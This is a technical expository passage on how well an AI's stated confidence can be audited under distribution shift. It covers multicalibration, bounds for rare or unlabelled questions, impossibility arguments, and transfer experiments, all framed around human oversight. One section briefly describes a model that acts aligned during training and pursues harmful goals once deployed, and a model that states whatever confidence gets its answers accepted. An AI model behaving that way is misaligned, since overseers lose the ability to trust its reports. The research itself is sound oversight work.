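Multicalibration improved the forest's estimate in 11 of the 12 demographic groups. It also beat reweighting done separately for each group in 7 of the 12, even though that method used the target's unlabelled records. Most of the overall improvement, however, came from the plain forest, which cut the error from 10.10 points to 1.11. Multicalibration then removed about half of the remaining error.

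The multicalibrated forest put mortality in the youngest group at about 4.0%, when the true rate was 2.2%. The error of 1.76 points is small compared with the other errors, but it is 79% of the true rate. The theorem bounds only absolute error, so it is of little use to an overseer who wants to estimate how often an AI makes a rare mistake.

The second experiment tested what happens when the tester anticipates the wrong kind of shift. The task was to estimate how many people voted in the 2014 American midterm election, using 31,319 online interviews and 20,000 records from better surveys. The researchers modelled how the two samples differ, then raised the model's odds to higher powers to create more extreme targets. They did this with a logistic regression, a logistic regression with interactions between pairs of variables, and a decision tree.

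A forest corrected with ridge regression, which tests roughly linear functions, had low overall error, competitive with reweighting. A forest corrected with decision trees did well when a tree had generated the shift but made considerable errors when a logistic model had. According to *Universal Adaptability*, Kim and Kern's slides on the same work, the targets were weighted samples from the online interviews. This made the relation between a person's characteristics and voting the same in source and target. The simulation therefore tests the choice of functions but could not have exposed a concept shift.

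Which class of functions is safest depends on the shifts one expects. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, suggest trees as the safer default when little is known about the shift. In their simulations, some targets concentrated on regions with complicated boundaries, such as the 15% of inputs with the highest score on a made-up measure of difficulty. Trees reduced the errors there far more than constant or linear corrections did. But trees failed on the logistic shifts in the voting experiment.

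Ye and Li also tried hiding the variables that defined the groups. Without them, no method improved the average group error by more than a negligible amount, even with trees. This supports the earlier point that tests can use only the information recorded in a question's description.

### Rare questions

A small tolerance α can still be useless, because the density ratio multiplies it. Suppose the overseer has tested easy questions and hard questions as two groups, and each group's weighted error on the source is at most 0.01. In the notation above, c is 1 for members of the group, so the weighted error is the group's average error times its share of the source. The target is half easy and half hard.

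If hard questions make up 10% of the source, their density ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5, and the ratio for easy questions is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The error on the target is then at most

0.56 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.056.

That is a useful bound. An average confidence of 80% would mean that somewhere between 74% and 86% of the answers are right.

If hard questions make up only 0.1% of the source, their density ratio is 500, and the hard term alone is 500 × 0.01 = 5. An error cannot exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out. Any AI would also have passed the 0.01 threshold on hard questions, because their weighted error in the source could not exceed 0.001 even if the AI were fully confident and wrong on every one of them.

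Ye and Li give a general form of this. If the target is the source reweighted in proportion to a tested, nonnegative function h, the error on the target is less than α divided by the average of h over the source. For a target made up only of hard questions, h is 1 on hard questions and 0 elsewhere, so its average is their share of the source. With α = 0.01, the bound is 0.1 when that share is 10% and 10 when it is 0.1%.

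To get back to a bound of about 0.056 in the second case, the overseer would need a tolerance of 0.0001 for the hard group. She would have to estimate the AI's success rate on hard questions to within about 0.1, which takes roughly 100 labelled hard questions. If she labels source questions at random, she has to label about 1,000 to find that many when 10% of them are hard, and about 100,000 when 0.1% are. She can avoid most of this labelling by picking out hard questions first and labelling only those, but only if she can recognise them and get correct labels for them. Hard questions may be rare in the source because people could seldom label them.

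If the source contains no hard questions, the bound does not exist. Kim and Kern write in their slides, "Multicalibration cannot create information!" They add that propensity scoring cannot either.

### Correct averages and calibrated confidence

So far we have concluded only that the AI's average confidence on the target matches its success rate there. This does not imply that its confidence is calibrated on the target.

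In the earlier table of coding and legal answers, the AI's average confidence matched its accuracy in each subject, and its confidence levels were exactly calibrated over both subjects together. But on legal questions it was right 70% of the time whether its confidence was 80% or 60%. If the target contains only legal questions, the average confidence of 70% is still correct, but an overseer who accepts answers with a confidence of at least 75% will accept all those marked 80%, and 30% of them will be wrong instead of the 20% she expects.

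Correct averages are enough to tell an overseer how many answers in a large batch are wrong, but to decide which ones to accept, she needs calibration on the target itself.

Ye and Li's Theorem 9 treats the two conclusions separately. For correct averages, the density ratio must lie in or near the class of functions tested, as in the derivation above. For multicalibration on the target, the tests on the source have to use products. Each product multiplies an anticipated density ratio by a group that should be calibrated on the target. To cover confidence levels as well, we include the level in the product:

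c(x) = w(x) × [1 if x is in the group, otherwise 0] × [1 if p(x) = v, otherwise 0].

If the source errors for all these products are at most α, the error on the target is at most α plus a constant times the distance between the true density ratio and the nearest anticipated ratio. In the legal example, the missing test is the product of "legal" and "stated 80%". That slice is a quarter of the source, and confidence there is 0.1 too high, so its weighted error is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.01.

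The products are much more demanding than the original tests. If hard questions are again 10% of the source, and the AI spreads its confidence on them evenly over ten bands, each band of hard questions is 1% of the source. A tolerance of 0.01 still guarantees that average confidence on hard questions is within 0.1 of the AI's actual success rate on them, but the bound for a single band is 0.01/0.01 = 1, which is the largest gap possible. An audit can therefore have enough data to estimate the AI's overall success rate on a harder target but far too little to estimate how often the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct there.

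*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) also proves that, under covariate shift, a still stronger conclusion can hold: the AI's confidence on the target is nearly the best that anyone could give from the questions alone. For this, the class of functions must also contain the products with density ratios, and must be rich enough to improve on a constant prediction wherever the best predictor would. But to guarantee a squared error within 0.03 of the best possible for a predictor with ten confidence levels, the theorem requires a multicalibration error of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. This measure squares the gaps, so the typical gap would be about six billionths. No realistic number of labels could establish that, so the result holds only in principle.

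Researchers have extended the first conclusion, about averages, to other kinds of output. *Multi-CATE* (2024) applies it to the effects of medical and other treatments in populations whose make-up is unknown in advance. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) applies similar reasoning to systems that return a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a confidence. The method can ensure that the set contains the correct answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%, for every covariate shift in a chosen class at once. That 90% is also an average over the target, so the set may contain the correct answer less than 90% of the time for some kinds of question and more for others.

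### Several sources

An overseer often has labels from several sources, such as exam questions, old customer queries and solved research problems. Ye and Li extend their theorem to this case by giving each source its own density ratio to the target. When the tested functions match those ratios exactly, each matching function has an average value over its own source, and the bound is α divided by the smallest of these averages. The source that resembles the target least therefore determines the bound.

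Ye and Li require only that the errors be small on the pooled data, which is too weak a condition. Errors that cancel in the pool may not cancel when each source receives its own weights. Suppose there are three kinds of question and two sources of equal size. The kinds make up 60%, 20% and 20% of the first source, 20%, 20% and 60% of the second, and a third each of the target. The AI's confidence is 0.3 too high on the first and third kinds and 0.8 too low on the second. Weighting the pooled data by either source's density ratios gives an average error of exactly zero, yet on the target the confidence is about 0.07 too low on average. Testing each source separately with its own ratios exposes the error.

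A simpler option is to treat the pool as one source with one density ratio. This also relaxes the overlap condition, because each kind of target question then needs to appear in at least one of the original sources, rather than in all of them as separate ratios require.

### When the relation itself changes

Nothing above protects against concept shift. Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to cover it by letting a group depend on the outcome as well as the input, such as "hard questions that the AI got wrong". The density ratio becomes w(x, y), the frequency of questions with a given outcome in the target divided by their frequency in the source. If the AI gets 70% of hard questions right in the source but 40% in the target, and hard questions are equally common in both, those with right answers get a weight of 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, and those with wrong answers get a weight of 0.6/0.3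 = 2.

The earlier derivation then works with w(x, y) in place of w(x). If w(x, y)(y − v) averages zero on the source at each confidence level v, the AI's confidence is calibrated on the target, even though the relation has changed. Wu and colleagues prove that if this condition holds only approximately, with error α, no relabelling of the confidence levels could lower the squared error on the target by more than 2√α. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for sets of answers, provided the joint density ratio belongs to the chosen class.

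A predictor that gives the true probabilities passes every test when groups depend only on the input, but there may be no useful predictor that does so with joint groups, which also depend on whether the answer is correct. If the only recorded fact about a question is that it is hard, no single confidence can be right both in a setting where 70% of such answers are correct and in one where 40% are. The extreme case is the function h(x, y) = y, which picks out the correct answers. Among answers with confidence v, the average of y(y − v) is the fraction correct times 1 − v. Calibration makes the fraction correct equal to v, so passing the test requires v(1 − v) = 0. Only a predictor that always gives 0% or 100% and is always right could pass. An overseer therefore cannot prepare for every possible concept shift and has to choose which ones to guard against.

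Passing the tests for the shifts an overseer chooses amounts to finding features of a question whose relation to correctness stays the same across those shifts. Wu and colleagues prove that this form of multicalibration is equivalent to invariance, an established goal in machine learning. Invariance means that a single predictor makes the best possible use of its features in every environment, where an environment is a setting that supplies its own data. Suppose the overseer has labels from two environments, exams and a workplace, with three times as many from exams. She looks only at answers that the AI repeated when asked a second time. In each environment, half of these answers are short.

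| Answers that the AI repeated | Exams, fraction right | Workplace, fraction right | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Long | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| All | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

Assigning 95% confidence to short answers and 85% to long ones is correct on the pooled data but off by 15 points in the workplace. Assigning 90% to both is calibrated in each environment and in any mixture of the two. Its Brier score on the pooled data is 0.0025 worse because it ignores answer length, which is informative there. It also doesn't help in a third environment where repeated answers are right only 60% of the time.

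To use this method, the overseer needs labelled data in which the relation already varies. Wu and colleagues describe two ways to get the joint groups. If each labelled example has a record of its environment, a classifier can learn to predict the environment from the question and the outcome together, and its probabilities give the density ratios. Without such records, they train a first model and give more weight to examples where its squared error is large, on the assumption that these come from a neglected part of the population. Both approaches need correct labels from the source but none from the target, and both assume that the target differs from the source in a way that can already be seen within the source.

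Their experiments suggest that this partly works. They measured prediction error rather than calibration, and compared their method with ordinary training and with a model trained on labelled data from the target. In predicting income across occupations, their method's error was 0.428, against 0.487 for ordinary training and 0.332 for the model with target labels, so it closed a little over a third of the gap between the two. In predicting a ship's power consumption, it closed about two fifths of the gap (1.61, against 1.92 and 1.18), though the results varied considerably between runs. In estimating poverty from satellite images of new countries, they computed the correlation between predictions and true values separately for urban and rural areas. With their method, the lower of the two correlations was 0.50, barely above the 0.48 for ordinary training and well below the 0.71 for the model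 with target labels.

Wu and colleagues' results on the ship data bear directly on whether a test record predicts performance elsewhere. They trained many versions of each model and compared the errors on source and target. With ordinary training, a version that did better on the source did not reliably do better on the target. The two errors were strongly correlated when the models were trained with their method, so a developer could choose between versions by their source results. But all the versions shared one architecture and one dataset, and the researchers could confirm the correlation only because they had labels for the target.

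## What can be proved about inputs that never receive labels

The bounds for a new mix of inputs hold only if the source includes labeled examples of every kind of target question. Many uncheckable questions fail this requirement because nobody has ever established the correct answer to a question of that kind. For these questions, a short argument shows that a test record of any length guarantees nothing by itself.

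### Two worlds with the same labels

Suppose every question has a yes-or-no answer, and the overseer has as many correct labels as she likes for the checkable questions but none for the uncheckable ones. Suppose also that there are two possible worlds, A and B, with the same questions. Every checkable question has the same correct answer in both worlds, but every uncheckable question has opposite correct answers in A and B.

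The AI gives the same answers in both worlds, so if it gets 90% of the uncheckable questions right in world A, it gets 10% right in world B. If it states 90% confidence in each of these answers, it is calibrated on them in world A and overconfident by 80 percentage points in world B. But the overseer has the same labels, unlabelled questions and statements from the AI in both worlds. Any method of setting, correcting or auditing confidence can use only these data, so it gives the same result in both.

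The general limit comes from the most extreme pair of worlds, A and B. The AI gets every uncheckable question right in A and every one wrong in B. If a method assigns confidence p to an answer, its error is 1 − p in A and p in B. The two errors add up to 1, so the larger is at least one half. Choosing p at random does not help, since the average errors also add up to 1. In the worst case, no method can do better than assigning 50% to every answer, which requires no data.

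If only some target questions are uncheckable, the uncertainty they add about overall accuracy is limited to their share of the target. Suppose they make up 30% of the target, and the AI gets 90% of the other questions right. Its overall accuracy is then between 63% and 93%. More labels for checkable questions can make both ends of this range more precise, but the range will still be 30 percentage points wide.

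The AI may have evidence that the overseer lacks. It may have read thousands of experimental reports that bear on an uncheckable question, and it may be that it would have answered differently if the truth were different. This is the main reason to consult such an AI. But the overseer would have the same data if the AI made exactly the same statements without good evidence. She can't tell the two cases apart, so the argument applies to her even if the AI knows the answer.

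### Groups that can be identified but not audited

Adding "uncheckable questions" to the group collection does not solve the problem. An audit needs both a rule that identifies each group and the fraction of correct answers in each slice. For uncheckable questions, it is often easy to write a rule such as "forecasts of events after 2060" or "claims about how a patient would have fared on another drug", but nobody has labels from which to calculate the fraction. The AI's mistakes on a marked exam, by contrast, have labels, but usually no rule identifies them in advance.

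A larger collection does not help, even if it contains every function. Each test for a new mix of inputs takes a weighted average of the error y − p(x) over source questions, where y and p are the same in both worlds. Each test therefore gives the same result in both, even if it also uses confidence levels. An AI can pass all of the tests with zero error and still be wrong about every uncheckable question.

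The definitions give small groups little or no protection, so a group with no source questions passes automatically, even though it was never audited. A group that contains both checkable and uncheckable questions, such as all legal questions, can also mislead, because its result depends entirely on the checkable ones.

Some methods try to make source and target inputs look similar to the network. In domain-adversarial training, one part of the network predicts the label and another predicts which set an input came from. The network learns features that improve the first prediction and worsen the second. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that making the inputs look similar cannot create labels where the source has no information.

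If a simple rule separates checkable from uncheckable questions, a model can probably learn it and may then behave differently on the two kinds, even without any intention to deceive. Training can reward confidence that matches the labels where labels exist, but it may leave the model free to state whatever confidence gets its answers accepted on other questions. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a worse possibility, in which a model behaves just like an aligned one during training and pursues harmful goals once deployed. Both models could have equally good calibration records on checkable questions.

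### Is the construction contrived?

A natural objection is that the world does not work like this. Arithmetic and physics do not change when people can no longer check the answers. Learning from data always requires ruling out some possibilities in advance, and a similar construction would imply that tomorrow's weather forecast is worthless.

This is a good reply to the extreme case, but a milder pair of worlds is realistic. Suppose people stop being able to check answers at about the point where questions become hard for the AI too. Its success rate on uncheckable questions might then be 90% or 40%, and the same labels would fit both. The safest single estimate is 65%, which could still be off by 25 points. To do better, the overseer has to rule out some worlds for reasons that don't come from the labels.

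Learning theorists have studied several assumptions that could do this. Most of their theorems are about programs that predict a yes-or-no label. We can apply these theorems here by letting the label be whether the AI's answer is correct.

### One simple rule for both regions

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, consider a learner with labelled source data and unlabelled target data. They examine three assumptions:

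- Covariate shift holds.
- The source and target inputs look similar to a limited class of tests.
- Some rule in a known class has a low error on both source and target. They write λ for the smallest possible sum of its two errors.

Covariate shift is provably not enough when combined with only one of the other two assumptions, similar inputs and a small λ. For any learner and any sample size, there is a case where the learner has at least a 50% chance of an error rate of at least one half. Similar inputs and a small λ are sufficient together, without assuming covariate shift.

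The proofs use pairs of worlds. In one example, the inputs are points on a line, with the source on the odd multiples of a tiny step and the target on the even multiples. Every source point has the label 0, and the target points all have the label 1 in one world and 0 in the other. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because, within each, no point has two different labels. Any interval contains nearly the same share of source points as of target points, so a test based on intervals finds almost no difference. But in the world where the target labels are 1, no rule with a single cut-off does well on both sets, so assuming a small λ rules that world out.

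A small λ is not enough by itself, because the target may resemble only a tiny part of the source. If the target resembles 1% of the source, two rules can disagree about every target question and each be about 99% right on the source. An overseer may therefore be right that some simple rule works almost everywhere without knowing which rule works on the questions she cares about.

Ben-David and colleagues also explain why covariate shift is a weak assumption when inputs are varied. If no input appears in both samples, as is usual for questions described by their full text, any set of labels satisfies the assumption. They give two tasks that a learner cannot distinguish using its data. Reweighting the source to resemble the target reduces the target error from 100% to nearly zero in one task, but raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other.

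We can see the remaining uncertainty in a recent bound from *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*:

target error ≤ multiaccuracy error + discrepancy + λ.

The learner can make the multiaccuracy error small using source labels. The discrepancy is the largest increase, from source to target, in how often any rule in the class disagrees with the predictor, and unlabelled questions are enough to estimate it. But in general nobody can estimate λ without target labels. Earlier bounds also added the source error of the best rule. Without that term, the guarantee improves from 15% to 10% when one rule is the best on both sets, with 5% error on each, and the discrepancy is zero.

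The choice of class determines where the two-worlds problem appears in this bound. Suppose the AI gets every checkable question right, and we predict that it is always right. If the class includes the rule "right on checkable questions, wrong on the others", the discrepancy is 1 and the bound is useless, but the overseer can see that. If the class contains only "always right" and "always wrong", the discrepancy is zero, but λ is 1 in the bad world and she cannot see it. With a small class, she therefore gets a low bound only by assuming that λ is small.

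### Smoothness

Another assumption, smoothness, is that similar questions have similar chances of a correct answer. Suppose this chance changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, where distance measures how different two questions are. If the chance is 0.9 for a labelled kind of question, it is at least 0.7 for a question 0.4 units away. Beyond 1.8 units, the assumption guarantees nothing. Smoothness therefore rules out the bad world only for uncheckable questions close to checkable ones.

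The guarantee also requires a good measure of distance. The equations x² + y² = z² and x³ + y³ = z³ look almost the same, but only the first has solutions in positive whole numbers.

Even with overlap, learning without target labels can take a very large number of examples. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) proves that the number needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. Suppose an AI gets exactly half of a trillion possible questions right. The source draws evenly from all of them, and the target contains either only the half it gets right or only the half it gets wrong. A learner could work out which half from a single target label. Without one, it has to find a question that appears in both the source and target samples. To be at least 90% sure of an error rate of at most 10%, it needs about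 775,000 questions in the two samples together, according to the formula reported in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020).

Smoothness does not remove the need for many examples when questions have many features. Suppose d numbers between 0 and 1 describe each question, and questions with opposite labels are always at least a third of a unit apart. For the same accuracy, the survey's lower bound is about 812,000 examples when d is 20 and about 850 billion when d is 40.

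The survey also includes a guarantee for a method that copies the label of the nearest source question and uses no target data. The guarantee requires overlap as well as smoothness. If the source contains every kind of target question at least half as often as the target does, the theorem guarantees the same accuracy with about 39 billion labels when d is only 2. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the guarantee is of little use to an overseer.

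### A known class and the option to abstain

An overseer can require less of the learner by letting it withhold some predictions. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the true function belongs to a known class and is the same in source and target. The target inputs can be arbitrary, even chosen by an adversary. The class must have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way.

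Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Find a rule in the class that fits all the labelled source data.
2. Search the class for a rival that agrees with this rule on every labelled question but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the target questions.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree.
4. Repeat with the remaining questions until no such rival exists.

Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the target, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, the surviving predictions are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the target questions. The true function is in the class and agrees with all the labels, so if the chosen rule were still wrong on more than that, the true function would be a rival and the algorithm would not have stopped.

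This directly addresses the two worlds. If the class contains a function for each world, the two functions are rivals, so the algorithm abstains on the uncheckable questions. If the class excludes the bad world, the algorithm can answer those questions, and its answers are reliable as long as the exclusion was justified.

A known class can sometimes support conclusions far beyond the labelled data. Suppose we can measure the difficulty of questions, and the AI is right below some unknown cut-off and wrong above it. If it fails checkable questions at difficulty 7, the learner can conclude that it also fails at difficulty 100, where nobody has labels. But if it succeeds on every checkable question up to difficulty 7, the cut-off could be 7.1 or 1,000, so the learner has to abstain on anything harder. Under this assumption, an overseer can therefore learn that the AI fails on questions harder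 than the checkable ones, but can never establish that it succeeds on them, which is what they would need to know to trust it there.

The guarantee limits both the errors on the target and the rejections on the source. With a VC dimension of 10 and 100,000 examples each from the source and the target, the error rate on the target is at most about 20%, with 95% probability. With 10 million examples from each, the limit falls to about 2.3%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, halving the combined rate of errors and rejections takes about four times as many examples.

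These rates are shares of all target questions, including those on which the learner abstains. If the learner makes predictions for only 4% of the target questions, an overall error rate of 2.3% would mean that more than half of its predictions are wrong. An overseer who acts on the predictions therefore needs to know how many the learner made.

If source and target do not overlap, the learner may reject every target question. When some questions are at most five times as common in the target as in the source, a learner that rejects 1% of the source can reject those questions in at most 5% of the target. If the best function in the class has an error of 1% on both sets, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections together stay below roughly 10%, ignoring constants.

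Goldwasser and colleagues tried a version of the method on handwriting. The source contained only lower-case letters, and the target also included capitals. The method was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were capitals or letters that an adversary had chosen. In this case, the method set aside the unfamiliar inputs, as an overseer would want.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole target

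The search for rivals can take far too long, even for simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, found faster algorithms by letting the learner reject the target as a whole. If the learner accepts, its error on the target must be at most ε, with high probability. It must also accept, with high probability, when source and target inputs have the same distribution. When the distributions differ, it may reject.

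In the basic version, a single function from a known class labels both source and target. In a more general version, even the best function makes some errors, and the guarantee becomes ε plus a constant times λ. Klivans and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this dependence on λ. They make no assumptions about the target inputs, but the source inputs must follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction.

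One method applies to halfspaces, which are rules that add up weighted features and compare the total with a cut-off. The learner estimates the weights so precisely that only inputs near the cut-off remain in doubt. It then counts the unlabelled target inputs that are in doubt and accepts if there are few. This can certify success as well as failure, even far from the labelled data, because that data contains enough examples of both to locate the cut-off.

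If the AI is right almost every time on the source, the learner cannot locate the boundary. The learner then has to compare the source and target on the averages of the features and of products of several features. If these averages match closely enough, the learner can conclude that the AI will also be right almost every time on the target. A nearly perfect record can therefore be harder to extend to unfamiliar questions than one with a fair number of failures.

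Some plausible assumptions are too weak for this approach to be practical. Suppose a hundred yes-or-no features record what makes a question difficult, and adding a difficulty never turns a wrong answer into a right one. Correctness is then called a monotone function of the features. Klivans and colleagues show that certifying monotone functions takes time exponential in the number of features d, while ordinary learning takes time roughly exponential in √d. For a hundred features, ignoring constants, that is 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰.

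A later paper, *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025), extends the approach to predictions that are numbers rather than yes-or-no labels, which is closer to the problem of stated confidence. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the source can have any distribution, rejecting whole targets is no easier than abstaining on single inputs, up to polynomial factors. Rejecting whole targets is therefore hard even for halfspaces, under standard hardness assumptions. The paper also shows that the difficulty for halfspaces disappears if the learner can choose which source inputs to label. An overseer may therefore learn more by choosing which checkable questions to label than by using whatever labels she already has, but she still cannot get a label for an uncheckable question.

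### Inductive bias

In practice, no one restricts a large AI system to a short list of possible functions and proves that the list includes the true one. Training selects one of the many functions that fit the training data, and its tendency to select some over others is called inductive bias. According to AISI, this bias depends on factors such as the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the order of the training data. On uncheckable questions, it takes the place of the explicit assumptions in the theorems.

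Suppose one model bases its confidence on how well several independent arguments agree, while another bases it on how familiar the topic is. Both might be well calibrated on exam questions, where familiar topics tend to be easier. But the second model could be badly overconfident on an unsolved problem in a familiar field. The overseer cannot tell from the exam results which model she has.

An overseer with good reason to think that training favours the first kind of model would have grounds for trust beyond what the labels alone provide. Such reasons are currently hard to find. AISI notes that most explanations of why language models fail on unfamiliar inputs were devised after the fact and could not have predicted the failures. She can get indirect evidence by withholding the labels of one checkable task during training and calibration, then using them to check whether the model is calibrated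 on that task. But to apply the result to uncheckable questions, she must still assume that the model treats them the same way it treats that task.

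## Experiments on moving confidence from one checkable task to another

Researchers have often tested language models by treating a checkable task as if it were uncheckable, and they have begun to do the same with robots. They fit a measure of confidence using labels from one task, then apply it unchanged to a second task. They have the answers to the second task but use them only to score the result.

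Researchers may freeze a threshold above which an overseer accepts answers, a formula that turns a raw signal into a probability, or the AI itself after training it to state its confidence. They can then test whether the confidence is still calibrated on the new task, or only whether right answers still receive higher confidence than wrong ones. For the second test they mostly use the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. We will call this the ranking score. Assigning confidence at random gives a score of 0.5.

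Confidence can lose its calibration on a new task even when its ranking score stays the same. Suppose an AI answers every question twice, and on every task the two attempts agree for 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. On a task where it gets 80% of questions right, the attempts agree on a right answer for 64% of questions and on a wrong answer for 4%, so 94% of the agreed answers are right. On a harder task where it gets 40% right, they agree on a right answer for 32% of questions and on a wrong answer for 12%, so only 73% of the agreed answers are right. The ranking score is 0.8 on both tasks, but an overseer who expected 94% of the agreed answers to be right on the harder task would be 21 percentage points too confident.

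She could correct this if she knew the AI's overall accuracy on the second task. The overall odds of a right answer fall from 4 to 1 on the first task to 2 to 3 on the second, a factor of six. Dividing the odds for agreed answers, 16 to 1, by six gives about 2.7 to 1, or 73%, which is correct. But nobody knows the overall accuracy on an uncheckable task, so confidence fitted on another task will be right only if the signal itself reflects how hard the new questions are.

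### The first experiments

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction problems. It remained moderately calibrated when tested on multiplication and division, and on questions with several correct answers. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. On new kinds of task, the models could still partly predict which questions they would get right, but their probabilities were less well calibrated.

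### A threshold from school mathematics

Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, ran a larger test on seven open models of up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The models solved problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems. For each solution, Balaji computed several signals of correctness. One summarises the probabilities that the model gave to the words it wrote, and another, called a probe, is computed from the model's internal state. Using labels for 67 to 158 problems per model, Balaji then looked for a certified threshold, meaning one for which, with 90% probability, the error rate among accepted solutions is at most a chosen target.

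Such a certificate takes many labels. If the true error rate is α, the chance of seeing no errors among m accepted solutions is (1 − α)^m. Balaji tries up to 20 thresholds, so each one is allowed a 0.1/20 = 0.5% chance of passing wrongly. A target error rate of 10% then requires at least 51 accepted solutions with no errors. A target of 5% requires at least 104, which is more than the entire calibration set for four of the seven models.

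With so few labels, the method often found no acceptable threshold and accepted nothing. This weakens the guarantee, because the 10% allowance applies across all possible sets of calibration labels, including those for which the method accepts nothing and so cannot be wrong. If the method issues a certificate with probability P, the chance that the certificate is wrong can be as high as 0.1/P. In one simulation with known error rates, the method issued a certificate 0.4% of the time, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. Most of the wrong certificates missed the target by a small margin, typically 4% to 12% of its value.

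Balaji then applied the thresholds to the same models' answers on science questions, common-sense questions, questions that combine several facts, and logic puzzles. The target for each of the 72 combinations of model, task and signal was the model's error rate on school mathematics. The error rate of the accepted answers exceeded this target in 40 of the 45 combinations where the new task was harder, by up to 28 percentage points, and met it in all 27 where the new task was easier.

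An overseer who accepted every answer would get the same split, meeting the target on easier tasks and missing it on harder ones, because the target is the error rate on school mathematics. The thresholds did little better than accepting everything. In the median combination, the error rate among accepted answers was 94% of the error rate among all answers. If 40% of a model's answers on a new task were wrong, typically about 38% of the answers accepted using the threshold would be wrong.

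The guarantee could also fail even when the task stayed the same. Balaji had two of the models write 32 solutions to each problem and kept the highest-scoring one. For the probe on one model, the error rate among accepted solutions rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target; for the probe on the other, it stayed at about 0.7. These figures are rough because the method rarely issued a certificate. Still, an overseer who uses a confidence score to choose between answers should calibrate it on answers chosen the same way.

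### Why difficulty matters

The worked example assumed a signal that ignores difficulty. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues measured how far stated confidence ignores difficulty, using a test called LifeEval. The test gives the AI a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The AI guesses the age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the true chance, so the researchers could change the difficulty without changing the subject.

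When a guess had to be within one year of the correct answer, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but their true chance of being right was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Stated confidence rose by 46 points while the true chance rose by 82, so the models were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest. People show the same pattern. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy indication of accuracy, so it changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

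The effect varied widely between models. Michael and colleagues estimated how much overconfidence grows as questions become harder, on a scale where 0 means that confidence falls as much as accuracy does and 1 means that it doesn't fall at all. Six ordinary chat models from 2024 and 2025 averaged 0.73, and Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. Five models that reason at length before answering averaged 0.17, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.05. So the effect isn't inevitable, at least when the difficulty is clear from the question, as it is with a one-year margin.

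An open conjecture gives a model much less indication that it has to guess. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, a far newer reasoning model, was badly overconfident on the conjectures described earlier. The unanswerable questions in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, such as the one about the Madrid kiosk, produced the opposite error. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and recalling words from books, was slightly underconfident on these questions. They are as hard as questions can be, but a model can easily detect that it has to guess.

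This suggests that the main danger is difficulty that the AI doesn't recognise. Some uncheckable questions, such as a forecast for 2060, are obviously hard, but others are hard in ways that are easy to miss. If a safety analysis has overlooked an unusual interaction between two valves, the text may give no sign of the omission, and the AI may miss it for the same reason the overseer does. Other uncheckable questions are easy for the AI. For example, an AI that has read every maintenance record may easily answer a question that no inspector has time to check. Confidence fitted on harder tasks would then tend to be too low, which usually does the overseer less harm than confidence that is too high.

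### Groups for language-model answers

An overseer could account for difficulty by calibrating separately on each kind of question. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied multicalibration to language models because a model can be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about US state capitals.

Questions for a language model don't come with group labels, as records about people do with attributes such as age and sex, so Detommaso and colleagues create groups in two ways. They convert each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar prompts have similar numbers, and sort the prompts into clusters. They also ask the language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt and group the prompts by its answers. A prompt can belong to several groups, for example "about mathematics" and "requires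 high-school knowledge".

The correction then works much like the original algorithm, but it tends to overfit when there are few labels. A slice for one group at one confidence level may contain only a handful of answers, so the auditor adjusts confidence to fit random variation. As one remedy, Detommaso and colleagues test all answers in a group with confidence of at most v, instead of exactly v. These larger slices give steadier estimates, and under a mild continuity condition, perfect multicalibration means the same thing with either kind of slice. Across several models and question sets, they report substantial improvements over existing methods in accuracy and in calibration within groups.

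The extra step helps most when an AI's errors differ between groups and the overseer has enough labels to estimate them. It still guarantees only that confidence matches accuracy on average within each group. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives medical questions as an example of a group. Within that group, confidence could be too high on rare diseases and too low on common ones.

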